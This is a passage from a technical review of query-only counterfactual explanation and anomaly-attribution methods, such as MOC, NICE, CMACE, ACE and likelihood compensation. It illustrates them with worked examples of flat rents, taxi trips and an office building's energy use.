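1. Create 20 candidates by drawing feature values from the ranges in the data. Then restore the case's own values for some features, mostly those that have little effect on the prediction.
2. Choose parents from the population, mix their features, and mutate the results by adding random noise to numbers and swapping categories. Reset each feature to the case's value with a probability of 0.4, which limits the number of changes.
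3. Query the model on the 20 new candidates and pool them with the old 20.
4. Keep the best 20, starting with the candidates that no other dominates. If only part of a group fits, prefer candidates that are unlike the rest.
5. Repeat for 175 generations, then return every undominated candidate from the whole run.

This takes about 3,500 queries, plus some to measure each feature's effect in step 1. The finite-difference search on the building model took 1,300 queries, but it produced only one counterfactual, and its weights were already fixed.

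In one of the package's worked examples, a random forest gave a loan applicant a 38 per cent probability of being a good credit risk. MOC searched for changes that would raise this to at least 60 per cent and returned 53 candidates. Only 22 reached the target, even though the search penalised those that fell short, and all 22 reduced the size of the loan. The package has a function that removes the other 31, and anyone who shows the results to an applicant should use it.

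MOC needs records to set the feature ranges and measure plausibility, but its four scores don't require those records to be the model's training data. The building manager could use the month of hourly records. But by default the search stays within the ranges in those records, so a manager with records from June would get no counterfactuals with December temperatures.

### The R package on a regression model

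The package also contains two simpler methods. WhatIf returns the nearest existing record with a prediction in the target interval. NICE (nearest instance counterfactual explanations) starts from such a record and copies its values into the case one feature at a time, choosing at each step the feature whose change gives the best reward, until the prediction reaches the interval. Both methods were originally for classifiers, and Dandl and colleagues extended them to regression.

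One regression example uses NICE. The data describe 315 people by 13 features, such as age, diet and alcohol consumption, and a regression tree predicts the concentration of retinol in their blood plasma. The tree predicted 343 ng/ml for one person, and the goal was to find changes that would raise the prediction to at least 500 ng/ml. A higher level of beta-carotene in the plasma was enough by itself, whereas changing only the person's age did not affect the prediction.

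Dandl and colleagues say a person could raise beta-carotene by eating more kale or carrots, but they warn that counterfactuals that ignore causal relations are generally unsuitable as recommendations for action. A higher beta-carotene measurement would raise the tree's prediction, but the example gives no evidence that eating kale would raise anyone's retinol.

For regression, NICE starts only from records that the model predicted accurately, so it also needs the true outcomes. The example required an error below 0.5 ng/ml. A regression tree predicts the same average for everyone in a leaf, so few people are likely to have a true value that close to their prediction, and the nearest one who does may be quite unlike the case being explained. A building manager using NICE could compare predictions with meter readings, but would have to choose a more realistic margin of error.

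Dandl and colleagues measured quality and run time only on classifiers. They explained ten cases for each of five model types on six datasets. MOC's counterfactuals were usually closer to the case and changed fewer features than those from NICE, while NICE's were closer to real records. WhatIf changed the most features but was the fastest. NICE was faster than MOC on small datasets but took about twice as long as MOC with 100 features, where it may have to evaluate 5,050 candidates for each of its three reward functions. Generating all the counterfactuals took 37 hours on 14 processors. The models ran on the researchers' own machine, so the number of queries is probably a better guide than these times for a model behind a vendor's interface.

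### GeCo and CMA-ES

GeCo is also an evolutionary method, but it minimises a single distance and places more emphasis on realistic changes. It starts with a population of copies of the case with very few features changed. It then combines and mutates candidates, keeps the best, and stops when the top few all give the desired outcome and no new candidate has displaced any of them.

GeCo takes every new value from its database. If the records contain flats of 55 and 60 m² but none in between, it cannot propose 58.3 m², so the owner gets 60 m² with a predicted rent of 720. An analyst can also group features, such as education and income, so that they change only to a combination that some real person has. Other rules can require that age only increases, or that a higher degree adds at least four years to a person's age. The building manager could use the same kind of rule to keep the hour of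 the day consistent with the amount of sunlight.

Schleich and Zhang say that GeCo has to examine thousands of candidates. It runs up to five times faster by storing only the features in which each candidate differs from the case being explained and by simplifying the model's code for the features that stay fixed. Simplifying the code requires access to it, so someone with only query access can run the same search but has to wait for every prediction.

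CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) is a general-purpose optimiser that draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution over the inputs. After each round, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the best candidates and stretches the distribution in the directions that led to improvement. *CMACE* (Yin and Yang, 2024) uses CMA-ES to find counterfactuals for binary classifiers, minimising the distance from the original case plus a large fixed penalty if the class has not changed.

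All invalid candidates get the same penalty, however close they are to being valid, so the search has nothing to guide it among them. Yin and Yang therefore start the search from training examples that already have the desired class, giving the most weight to those near the decision boundary, and it moves back towards the case from there. The same approach would suit the tree-based rent model. Starting from real flats with predicted rents of 700 or more, the search would try smaller and smaller flats until it reached the jump at 90 m².

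Yin and Yang compared their method, CMACE, with FOCUS, which smooths the splits of a tree model and so needs access to its internals. On the same four datasets and tree-based models, CMACE's counterfactuals were closer to the original case on average in 22 of 24 settings and equally close in the other two. For random forests on credit data, the average distance was 0.154 for CMACE and 0.186 for FOCUS. Someone who can only query a forest may therefore lose little, at least compared with someone using an approximate method like FOCUS.

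Yin and Yang also compared CMACE with BayCon, a query-only method based on Bayesian optimisation, on three other types of model. CMACE found a counterfactual for every test case, while BayCon missed a few, and CMACE's counterfactuals were usually closer to the original input. But they do not report how many queries either method used, so the comparison is of limited help to anyone who pays per query. They also warn that CMACE may not work with more than about a thousand features.

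### Choosing each query with a Gaussian process

Evolutionary methods use each prediction to rank a candidate and then mostly discard it. Spooner and colleagues' method keeps all the predictions and fits a Gaussian process to them, a statistical model that estimates the output at every input and the uncertainty of each estimate. The uncertainty is small near inputs the search has queried and grows farther away.

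The search uses the Gaussian process to choose the next query by its expected improvement. If ρ is the potential that scores each output and ρ* is the best score so far, the expected improvement at an input x is

the average of max(0, ρ(f̂(x)) − ρ*),

taken over the outputs f̂(x) that the Gaussian process considers possible. Suppose the owner wants 100 more than 600, and the best flat so far has a rent of 650, which scores 0.195. One untested flat will almost certainly get 655, for an improvement of 0.029. Another is equally likely to get 620 or 700. The first outcome would be no improvement and the second would add 0.173, so the average is 0.087. The search queries the second flat, although half the time it will turn out worse than the best one so far.

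The Gaussian process could model either the rent or the score, and Spooner and colleagues argue for modelling the rent. Suppose the search has queried the original 50 m² flat, with a rent of 600 and a score of 0, and a 66.7 m² flat, with a rent of 800 and a score of 0.073. A Gaussian process fitted to the rents estimates that flats between these two sizes have rents between 600 and 800, so one of them should have a rent near 700 and the top score of 0.368. A Gaussian process fitted to the scores has only two low values as data, and these don't indicate a peak in between.

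In a demonstration on a logistic regression with two features, modelling the output located the target region after seven or eight queries, while modelling the score had made no meaningful progress after eight. Modelling the output also lets the explainer reuse queries. If the owner next asks about 750, the rents collected so far are still valid data, whereas the old scores apply only to the question about 700.

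### What the convergence guarantee promises

Spooner and colleagues prove that their search finds an input with the best achievable score as the number of queries goes to infinity. They say it is the first method for regression counterfactuals with such a guarantee, and that the guarantee also holds for non-differentiable models. This is an advantage over gradient search, which can get stuck at a local optimum. But the guarantee sets no limit on how many queries are needed to find a good answer. Random search has a similar guarantee for a continuous model on a bounded range, since random inputs eventually come arbitrarily close to the best one.

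The guarantee also covers only the score of the output. A 100 m² flat at 14 km has a predicted rent of exactly 700, so it satisfies the guarantee just as well as the 58.3 m² flat at 4 km.

### Adult income and taxi trips

The first full experiment used a logistic regression that predicts whether a person has a high income. Spooner and colleagues took people under 30 whose predicted probability of high income was at least 90 per cent, and looked for changes that would lower it to 50 per cent. They compared their method with random search, Bayesian optimisation of the score, and L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient optimiser that here estimated its gradients by finite differences.

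Spooner and colleagues' method reached the highest scores after few queries. Random search beat the other two methods, including the finite-difference search, which is surprising because logistic regression is a smooth model. They suggest that L-BFGS-B may have stopped at a local optimum or been hindered by its limited memory.

The failure may also be due to the potential itself. Its slope is zero at the original output, and outputs on the wrong side of the original all score zero, so a gradient search that starts at the case has no direction to follow. The squared difference, (f(x′) − y′)², does not have this problem. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against finite differences in general.

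The counterfactuals were not especially close to the original people, with all four methods changing age by 15 to 18 years on average. The new method changed weekly working hours by 4.2, compared with 10.2 to 12.3 for the others. Spooner and colleagues say its other changes were consistent with theirs, but the average change in capital gains and losses ranged from −25,270 for random search to +54,590 for ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

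The second experiment was a true regression task. A boosted decision tree model predicted the duration of New York taxi trips, and the trip to be explained was a one-person ride of 0.41 km at 10 a.m. on a Monday in May. The search could add up to two passengers, move the trip by up to two days and two hours, and change the distance by up to one standard deviation. Spooner and colleagues also varied how many features could change at once.

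| Requested change | Features allowed to change | Counterfactual | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | 1 | 2.16 km longer | +19.6% |
| +20% | 2 | 1.12 km longer, two days later | +19.5% |
| +20% | 3 | 1.18 km longer, one day later, one hour earlier | +19.9% |
| +10% | 3 | 0.31 km shorter | +10.1% |
| +50% | 3 | 2.45 km longer, one day later, one hour earlier | +50.0% |
| +100% | 3 | 3.67 km longer, two days later, two more passengers | +56.7% |
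| +100% | all | 3.89 km longer, two days and one hour later, two more passengers | +57.9% |

The answer for +10 per cent is the most interesting because shortening the trip to about 100 metres made the model predict a longer duration. Spooner and colleagues suggest traffic, location or some confounding factor as the cause. The model may also have had few trips that short to learn from. Whatever the cause, someone responsible for the model would want to know about this behaviour, and a search that assumed longer trips take longer would have missed it.

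The first row is also odd, since a trip more than six times as long should take more than a fifth longer. The model may predict the logarithm of the duration, in which case a 20 per cent increase in output would mean a much larger increase in minutes. An explainer should check the scale of the output before reporting such percentages to a user.

A brute-force check confirmed that no allowed change could double the prediction, so anyone who reports the last two rows should also say that the target could not be reached.

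Spooner and colleagues used a Gaussian process with a kernel that assumes very smooth outputs, although the taxi model's predictions change in steps. The search came within a percentage point of every target it could reach, so the mismatch did little harm here. If the steps were larger, the Gaussian process would probably be a poorer guide to where to query next.

### Reducing the number of queries

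Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, start from the position of a bank that pays a third party for every call to a model and receives only "approve" or "reject". Their method, ACE (adaptive sampling for counterfactual explanations), also uses a Gaussian process and expected improvement. It differs from the method of Spooner and colleagues in that the distance from the case is part of the objective:

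d(x, x′) + λ |f(x′) − 0.5|,

plus terms for sparsity and plausibility. Here f is the probability of approval, which ACE has to estimate from the labels, and λ grows during the search, as it does in the method of Wachter and colleagues. ACE usually begins with 30 queries to fit the Gaussian process and then chooses the others one by one.

Guerrero and Rojas tested ACE on random forests for eight classification datasets. Its average number of queries ranged from 54 to 78 across the tests, compared with 772 to 3,730 for BayCon and 220 to 2,269 for MOC. The next table shows averages over 100 cases for each of the four datasets with only numeric features, with distances in standard deviations.

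| Dataset | ACE queries | BayCon queries | MOC queries | ACE distance | BayCon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 72 | 1,239 | 1,753 | 2.46 | 2.04 |
| Breast cancer | 67 | 2,045 | 890 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Software defects | 57 | 3,730 | 1,104 | 4.05 | 2.57 |
| Blood donation | 63 | 1,091 | 504 | 1.83 | 0.82 |

The savings are large, but BayCon's counterfactuals were closer to the case than ACE's on all four datasets, and less than half as far away on the blood donation data. ACE's were more plausible, but the plausibility measure was a smoothed version of the outlier test that ACE uses to discard candidates. The researchers also weighted the number of queries most heavily in their overall score. Their counts do not show how good BayCon's or MOC's best candidate was after 70 queries, which someone limited to a fixed number of queries would need to know.

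ACE is a method for binary classifiers, and Guerrero and Rojas did not test it on regression. Regression should be easier, because the model returns f directly and ACE would not have to estimate it from labels. For the owner, 700 would replace 0.5, and the weights would be rescaled to suit rents. An ordinary Gaussian process fitted to the rents would replace the one for labels. The adapted method would also fill the gap in the guarantee above, because an objective that includes distance ranks the 58.3 m² flat above the 100 m² flat at 14 km.

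### What "query-optimal" covers

In *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022) prove how few queries a search needs to find the nearest counterfactual, defined as the one that changes the fewest features, regardless of how far each moves. Their result applies to models that have two possible outputs and are monotone, meaning that raising a feature can only push the output in one direction.

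The obvious search tries every single feature, then every pair, and so on. With 1,000 features and a counterfactual that needs two changes, it may take about 500,000 queries. In general the number grows like d^Δ, where d is the number of features and Δ the number that must change. The algorithm of Blanc and colleagues needs at most

S^O(Δ) · log d

queries, where S is the model's sensitivity, the largest number of features that could each flip the output alone at any one input. The O hides a constant in the exponent, so the formula does not give an actual count. It does show that adding irrelevant features costs very little.

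The algorithm works because a decision tree can represent any such model exactly. The full tree may be enormous, but the search only has to compute the path the case follows and a few nearby paths. If changing one feature alone flips the output, that feature must appear on the case's path, so the search can ignore features that aren't on it.

"Optimal" refers to a matching lower bound. Every algorithm needs at least S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d) queries on some monotone model, where Ω again hides constants. Blanc and colleagues also show that a search may need about d queries if it starts from the case and always changes one feature of an earlier query, even when a single change is enough and S is 1.

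The question "is the rent at least 700?" meets their conditions, since the rent only rises with area and only falls with distance. The owner would learn from the algorithm that changing either feature alone is enough, but not by how much. The owner could find the amount by repeatedly halving an interval. Ten queries would narrow a range of 50 to 150 m² to one about 0.1 m² wide.

A building uses more energy in both cold and hot weather, so its energy use is not monotone in outdoor temperature and the result does not apply to the building manager's model. The result also does not cover finding the smallest change as measured by the distances that regression methods normally use.

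### Software that accepts regression models

As of December 2025, the R package accepted regression models for all three of its methods. It puts a common wrapper around the model, so the building manager could write a short function that sends inputs to the vendor's interface and returns the predictions. CARLA, a Python library that collects many counterfactual methods, covered only classification, and Dandl and colleagues say most Python libraries have the same limit.

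Users of DiCE's query-only modes should first check that the installed version accepts a numeric target if their model is a regression model. Spooner and colleagues built their search on GPyOpt, a general Bayesian optimisation library. Python users can build a similar search with any general-purpose optimiser, since the model only has to return a number and the rest of the objective takes a few lines of code.

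All the methods in the table below can run on query access alone.

| Method | Output | Data needed besides the case | Typical number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | number or class probability | records, for ranges and plausibility | about 3,500 with default settings; averages of 220 to 2,269 in the ACE tests |
| WhatIf (R version) | number or class probability | records | one per record |
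| NICE (R version) | number or class probability | records with true outcomes | one per record, plus up to 78 for 12 features |
| GeCo | score between 0 and 1 | records, for all new values | thousands |
| CMACE | binary class | training examples of the desired class | not reported |
| Spooner and colleagues | number or class probability | limits for each feature | seven or eight with two features; no totals for the larger tests |
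| ACE | binary class | records, for plausibility | 54 to 78 |
| Blanc and colleagues | binary class, monotone model | none | at most S^O(Δ) · log d |

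## Explaining why an observed value differs from the prediction

The rent model predicts 600 for the 50 m² flat at 4 km. Suppose the flat then lets for 540. The owner wants to know why the actual rent is 60 below the prediction. A building manager asks the same kind of question when a meter reading is far from the prediction. The gap between the observed value and the prediction is called the deviation.

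Likelihood compensation, the method of Idé and colleagues, searches for a small correction to the inputs that would have made the observed value likely. With the settings below, the correction for the flat is 2.90 m² less area and 0.48 km more distance. The model predicts 541 for a flat with those inputs, so a rent of 540 would have been unsurprising. The two changes serve as scores for how much each input is responsible for the deviation.

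### The objective

The method assumes that observed values scatter around the predictions in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the error spread. Under that assumption, an observed value y is most likely where its squared gap from the prediction is smallest. Writing δ for the correction, the method minimises

(y − f(x+δ))² / (2σ²) + (α/2)‖δ‖₂² + ν‖δ‖₁.

The second term penalises the size of the correction, and the third sets small components to exactly zero, as in CEM. (Idé and colleagues write λ for α, but here λ already stands for the weight on a missed target.)

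The example uses σ = 30, α = 0.5 and ν = 0, and measures both features in typical spreads, so the slopes are 120 for area and −100 for distance. For a linear model without the third term, each input's correction is

slope × deviation / (sum of squared slopes + ασ²).

The deviation is 540 − 600 = −60, and the denominator is 24,400 + 450 = 24,850. This gives −0.290 spreads of area and +0.241 spreads of distance, which are the −2.90 m² and +0.48 km above.

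In raw units, the same formula gives −0.23 m² and +0.97 km, which assigns nearly all the responsibility to distance. Idé and colleagues recommend rescaling every input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before applying the formula. They calculate the original mean and standard deviation from the records being explained, so rescaling doesn't require the training data.

They call ν the most important setting and say users have to tune it by hand to suit their business. With ν = 0.1, the flat's correction is −3.02 m² and +0.44 km. Distance drops out of the correction only when ν exceeds about 1.05, leaving a change of about −4.2 m². An owner who sees only that correction could easily conclude that location had nothing to do with the deviation.

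### Estimating the error spread

A gap of 60 is surprising if the model is usually within 30 of the real rent, but not if it often misses by 120. With σ = 120, the correction shrinks to −2.28 m² and +0.38 km.

Idé and colleagues estimate σ separately for each case. They average the squared deviations of the other records with known outcomes, giving more weight to records with similar inputs. If there are too few records, the user has to supply a constant.

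Idé and Abe later made this estimate much less local. They found that when users compare scores across cases, too much variation in σ hides meaningful differences. They suggest giving every record a base weight of at least 5 and adding up to 1 for similarity, so the most similar record counts at most 1.2 times as much as a distant one.

The error spread also helps decide which cases need explaining. If the errors are normally distributed, about one reading in 22 differs from its prediction by more than two error spreads. A month of 700 hourly readings would contain around 30 such deviations by chance, and the method will return a correction for any of them.

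### The search

The model's gradient is unavailable, so the search estimates it from queries:

1. Start with a correction close to zero.
2. Draw 1,000 random inputs around the corrected input, varying each feature by about one typical spread. Query the model on all of them and fit a linear regression. Its coefficients replace the gradient.
3. Multiply the current correction by 1 − κα, where κ is the learning rate. Then add κ × (remaining deviation / σ²) × the coefficients.
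4. Move every component towards zero by κν, and set any that would cross zero to exactly zero.
5. Reduce κ by 2 per cent and repeat until the correction settles.

With κ = 0.02, the first step for the flat is −1.6 m² and +0.27 km, which lowers the predicted rent to 567. The second lowers it to 553, and the search settles at 541. Idé and colleagues started with κ = 0.1, which is too high for the rent model. The first step would overshoot to 437, and the swings would grow for 16 iterations before the shrinking learning rate reduced them. Overshooting happens when the slopes are large compared with the errors, so a very accurate model needs a lower learning rate.

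The regression is fitted to widely spread samples, which helps with models that change in steps. The tree-based rent model has a gradient of zero at 50 m², but the regression would give a slope of about 1.7 per square metre because many of the sampled flats lie beyond the jump at 55 m².

The search can also stop because the estimated slope is zero, even though some of the deviation remains. This can happen if no nearby input gives a prediction equal to the observed value. Querying the model once more at the corrected input shows how much of the deviation the correction accounts for.

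### How close this is to Wachter's objective

Without the third term, dividing the objective by α/2 gives

(y − f(x+δ))² / (ασ²) + ‖δ‖₂².

This is Wachter and colleagues' objective with squared distance, the observed value as the target, and a weight λ = 1/(ασ²), which is 1/450 for the flat. Raising λ until the prediction reaches exactly 540 gives a correction of −2.95 m² and +0.49 km, almost the same as before.

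Idé and colleagues' description of their objective as "very different" therefore doesn't fit Wachter's method, which they could have run as a competitor by giving it their own gradient estimate. Some real differences remain:

| | Wachter and colleagues | Likelihood compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Target | any value the user asks about | the observed value |
| Weight on a miss | raised until the prediction is close enough | fixed by σ and α |
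| Penalty on changes | absolute changes, scaled by median absolute deviation (recommended) | squared and absolute changes |
| Starting point | several random inputs | close to the case |
| Cases per explanation | one | one or several, with a shared correction |
| Gradient | computed from the model | estimated from queries |
| Use of the result | an alternative input | a score for each input |

The fixed weight makes the search stop slightly short of the target. This is deliberate, since the observed value contains noise and there is no reason to match it exactly.

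The shared correction is useful for questions such as what went wrong yesterday, which need one explanation for 24 hourly readings. But it can hide opposite errors. In a linear model with a constant error spread, it depends only on the average deviation, so if a building used 50 kilowatts more than predicted for 12 hours and 50 less for the next 12, the correction would be zero.

### Methods that ignore the observed value

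Idé and Abe prove that three popular kinds of scores (LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients) don't depend on the deviation, even when the user applies them to f(x) − y instead of the prediction.

For LIME, subtracting the observed value from each of the model's outputs lowers the whole fitted line but leaves its slopes unchanged.

Shapley values assign each input a share of the gap between the case's prediction and the average prediction. An input's share is the change in the expected prediction when that input takes its actual value, averaged over the possible sets of other inputs that already have theirs. Each change is a difference between two expected predictions, so subtracting the observed value y from both leaves the change the same.

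Integrated gradients add up the model's gradient along a straight line from a chosen baseline input to the case. The observed value is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient.

For the flat, with an average flat of 60 m² at 5 km as the reference point, the scores are:

| Observed rent | LIME | Shapley values and integrated gradients | Likelihood compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 12 per m², −50 per km | area −120, distance +50 | −2.90 m², +0.48 km |
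| 600 | 12 per m², −50 per km | area −120, distance +50 | no correction |
| 660 | 12 per m², −50 per km | area −120, distance +50 | +2.90 m², −0.48 km |

The Shapley values correctly explain why the model predicts 600 for this flat rather than the 670 it predicts for the average one. They would be the same whether the observed rent was below, above or equal to the prediction.

The proof covers the plain difference f(x) − y, but users can also compute Shapley values for a model's loss, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) describes. *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (2024) expands the squared error and shows that the observed value stays in the formula, multiplied by the prediction. For the flat, the Shapley values of the squared error are −22,800 for area and +9,500 for distance if the observed rent was 540,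 but +6,000 and −2,500 if it was 660. Shapley values can therefore reflect a deviation, but these numbers are shares of an error, which are harder to interpret than a correction in square metres, and computing them still requires a reference flat or data.

Likelihood compensation may also add less to LIME than the proofs suggest. For a linear model, each correction is the slope times a number that is the same for every input, so anyone with LIME's slopes and the deviation could calculate it in one line. The two methods can differ more when the model is curved or when ν removes some inputs.

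Idé and Abe's comparison on real data partly fits this. They took the five largest outliers from each of three datasets and compared the methods' scores. On the California housing data, LIME and likelihood compensation ranked the inputs almost identically by absolute score (a rank correlation of 0.93) and always agreed on the top quarter, but their signs matched only 48 per cent of the time. The rank correlation was lower on the Boston housing data, at 0.59. LIME may often be good enough for someone who only wants to know which inputs to look at first, but likelihood compensation also gives the direction and size of the correction.

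### An earlier method from retail

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) had already presented a method for explaining large regression errors, in *Why Does My Model Fail?*, when Idé and colleagues claimed the first principled framework. They developed it for analysts at Ahold Delhaize, a Dutch retailer, who were forecasting monthly store sales. Lucic and colleagues had also noticed that LIME selected similar features whether or not the error was large.

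The Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP) method uses LIME to choose the most important features. It then replaces one feature at a time with random values from its normal range among well-predicted records, and queries the model. It keeps the values that bring the prediction close enough to the observed outcome, and reports a range for each feature. For the flat that let for 540, if "close enough" means within 50, any area between 40.8 and 49.2 m² would qualify.

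In one example, a store had a headcount of 226, above the range of 95 to 153 for a reasonable prediction. Its floor area, advertising costs, contract hours and number of transactions were also above their ranges. In a study with 75 participants, people who saw such explanations answered 81.1 per cent of objective questions about the model's predictions correctly. They also understood significantly better than a control group why the model made large errors.

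MC-BRP compares predictions with the observed value, so its explanations depend on the deviation. It needs only queries to the model and a set of records with known errors, which the building manager has. Idé and colleagues cite the method but describe it as a different formulation of the problem. The difference may be that likelihood compensation is "principled", since it follows from a stated probability model, while MC-BRP is a simulation with thresholds.

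Large errors do not always come from unusual feature values, although Lucic and colleagues assume they do. In the California data, one outlying area had far more people per household than average, but likelihood compensation scored that feature near zero because it hardly affects house values. The largest correction was to income, which was too low for such expensive houses.

### Tests on simple functions and house prices

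The first test in the 2021 paper used a function shaped like a Mexican hat, with a central peak surrounded by a dip. At the test point, one unit from the centre, the function's value is about 0.10. Idé and colleagues compared an observed value of 0.2 with one of 0. If the small penalty is ignored, the correction should be 0.34 towards the peak for the observed value of 0.2 and 0.41 away from it for the value of 0. Likelihood compensation gave corrections in opposite directions, while LIME, Shapley values and the Z-score (how unusual each input is on its own) each gave the same scores in both cases. This confirms the theory, but the researchers used the function's exact gradient, so they didn't test the search with queries.

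Idé and Abe (2023), in *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, give a simpler example whose answers are easy to check. Their function is 2cos(πx₁)cos(πx₂), which equals 0 at (½, 0). For observed values of 1, 0 and −1, the corrections to x₁ are −1/6, 0 and +1/6. LIME's score is −2π in all three cases, even when the observed value equals the prediction.

The second test in the 2021 paper used data on 506 districts of Boston and a random forest that predicted house prices from 13 inputs. Idé and colleagues explained the two largest outliers among the 101 districts kept out of training. Shapley values, LIME and likelihood compensation mostly agreed on a few important inputs, including the share of lower-status residents. In the expanded paper, Idé and Abe interpret the correction for one outlier to mean that its houses had slightly too many rooms for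 such a low price.

Likelihood compensation took several seconds per district on a laptop, while the Shapley values took about an hour because their exact definition requires evaluating all 53,248 combinations. Faster approximations exist, and Idé and Abe used one in their later experiments, so this comparison is a poor guide to how long Shapley values take in practice.

A more serious problem for the building manager is that Shapley values vary widely when there are few records. Idé and Abe computed them for one Boston outlier from ten random samples of 100 records each. The scores for the number of rooms varied by more than their own size. Likelihood compensation doesn't average over a reference population, so it avoids this source of variation.

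### The building in India

The office building provided the only test on a deployed system. Idé and colleagues computed one correction per day from 24 hourly readings. They set α = 0.5 and ν = 0.1 to suit the domain experts' preferences about sparsity and scale. In the month tested, 2 October and 18 to 20 October stood out as anomalous.

Around Thursday 19 October, the largest corrections were to the time of day and to the inputs that mark Saturdays and Sundays, so the model would have predicted the readings better if it had treated the day more like a weekend. The 19th was a national holiday, and many people were off work around that date. The other anomaly, 2 October, was also a national holiday. The model's inputs included the day of the week but not public holidays. Idé and colleagues concluded that the building's equipment was probably working and that the model was missing calendar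 information.

LIME's scores and the Z-scores mostly showed the ordinary weekly pattern. The researchers left out Shapley values because they had no training data. They could have tried the month of records instead, though the Boston results suggest that the resulting scores might have been unstable.

This is a good result for a method that had only queries and a month of readings. But the correction can only change inputs the model has, and "public holiday" was not one of them. The correction changed the weekend inputs instead, and people found the actual explanation by looking at a calendar. If the cause had been a power cut or a broken meter, the method would still have returned some combination of temperature, humidity and day of the week.

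The corrected input may also be impossible. The search treats the markers for Saturday and Sunday as ordinary numbers, so it can turn a Thursday into a day that is partly Saturday and partly Sunday. Restricting the search to valid values, as Wachter and colleagues did for race, would prevent this. Idé and Abe say that users can add penalties to exclude infeasible inputs, but their building experiment used only the two general penalties.

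The evidence from experts is thin. The researchers report only that the professionals they had interviewed "highly appreciated" the results. They give no ratings or comparison with another method, and the evidence comes from one project with one building. IBM later turned likelihood compensation into a product, which suggests commercial interest but doesn't show that the explanations are right.

### What a correction says about the cause

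The flat's correction has at least three possible explanations. Someone may have recorded the area wrongly, and the flat really has 47 m². The model may overvalue flats of this kind. Or the inputs and the model may both be fine, and the owner gave a friend a discount. All three would produce the same −2.90 m² and +0.48 km, so an investigator can use the correction to decide where to look, but not to determine which explanation is right.

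A wrong observed value causes similar trouble. Idé and Abe note that σ allows for ordinary noise in y, but argue that no attribution method could work if the error were much larger. A failed meter that reads zero will still get a correction, so it makes sense to check the meter before asking which inputs are responsible.

The IBM papers also describe the correction as an action that might bring a case back to normal, which can mislead. In one of their examples, a diabetes patient's disease had progressed less than the model predicted. The correction lowers the patient's body-mass index, because the model would then have predicted the milder progression. Losing weight might well be good for this patient, but the correction isn't evidence of that, because it shows only that the outcome would be typical of a thinner person.

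### The cost in queries

The original method depends on cheap queries. With 1,000 queries to estimate the gradient at each reading, a day of 24 hourly readings takes 24,000 queries per iteration. A hundred iterations would take 2.4 million, and explaining every day in October would take over 74 million, which would be prohibitively expensive if the vendor charges for each call.

Idé and Abe considerably reduced the number of queries by averaging the slopes from ten random steps for each input instead of fitting a regression to 1,000 samples. With 12 inputs, this takes 121 queries per reading, or about 2,900 per iteration for a full day. Ordinary finite differences would take 13 and 312, respectively, but they handle jumps in the predictions less well. Jumps can also distort the random-step estimate, since a very small step that crosses one gives an enormous slope that can dominate the average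 of ten.

A manager with a limited budget could first compute the deviations, which takes one query per reading, and then explain only the days with unusually large deviations.

### Adding uncertainty

Likelihood compensation returns a single correction for each input, with no measure of its uncertainty. Generative perturbation analysis (Idé and Abe, 2023) instead returns a probability distribution for each correction.

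The new method treats the correction as an unknown quantity that is probably close to zero, and treats the precision of the observations as unknown too. This changes the first term of the objective to

(a + ½) ln(1 + (y − f(x+δ))² / (2b)),

where a and b describe what the user assumes about the errors. The logarithm grows slowly, so one wild reading among several has less influence than it would with a squared error. The search for the best correction otherwise works much as before. The method then varies each input's correction over a grid of, for example, 100 values while holding the others at their best values, and calculates how probable each one is. With 12 inputs, that adds 1,200 queries for a single reading.

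On the Boston data, the distributions for the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents stood out from the rest. BayLIME, a version of LIME with uncertainty estimates, gave distributions of the same width for every input. The best corrections from the new method were close to those from likelihood compensation, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.98 on the three housing and diabetes datasets.

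Holding the other inputs fixed can make the distributions far too narrow. The rent model predicts 540 for a flat of 45 m² at 4 km, one of 50 m² at 5.2 km and one of 55 m² at 6.4 km. With normal errors and the same settings as before, the correction to area has a standard deviation of 2.5 m² if distance is fixed and 9.2 m² if it can vary. An owner who saw only the narrow distribution would be much too confident that the flat was too small for its rent. Idé and Abe say that the scores "may not decisively pinpoint the exact interpretation". They note that an outlying house could be a bargain for a buyer or a sign to the modeller that the model is missing something.

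Ide (2023) released a reference implementation of the method in August 2023. A later talk, *Computing Input Responsibility Scores in Black-Box Anomaly Detection* (Ide, 2024), presented predicting defects on semiconductor wafers as another application. The talk also summarized the assumption behind both methods as "likely = normal", where "likely" means likely according to the model. The electricity use on 19 October was unlikely by that standard, though it may have been normal for a public holiday.

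## Explaining models that score images and text

Most of the models discussed so far take a short list of features, each of which means something on its own. A 256 × 256 colour photograph instead contains roughly 200,000 pixel values, which mean little individually. According to *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025), editing them blindly is unlikely to produce a meaningful change.

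Suppose a model predicts the flat's rent from a photo of that size, and changing any pixel value by one brightness step out of 255 changes the prediction by 0.0005. Moving all 196,608 values one step in whichever direction raises the prediction then adds about 98. The model now predicts almost 700 for a photo that looks identical to the original. This counterfactual is very close to the case, but the owner learns nothing about flats from it. Finding it with finite differences would also take 196,609 queries per gradient.

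Text, unlike an image, can't be changed gradually, because there is no small step from "spacious" to "damp". Swapping words at random mostly produces nonsense. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) rejects random replacement because people can only learn from rewrites they can read.

The usual remedy is to have a generative model propose changes to the image or text, so that the model being explained only has to score realistic candidates. *LeapFactual* (2025) divides earlier image methods into those that optimise the image, which need a differentiable classifier, and those that give the generative model the desired output as an extra input, which can work with any classifier. Most of this work, including *LeapFactual* and *CounterFlow* (2026), still concerns classifiers.

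### Separating the output from everything else

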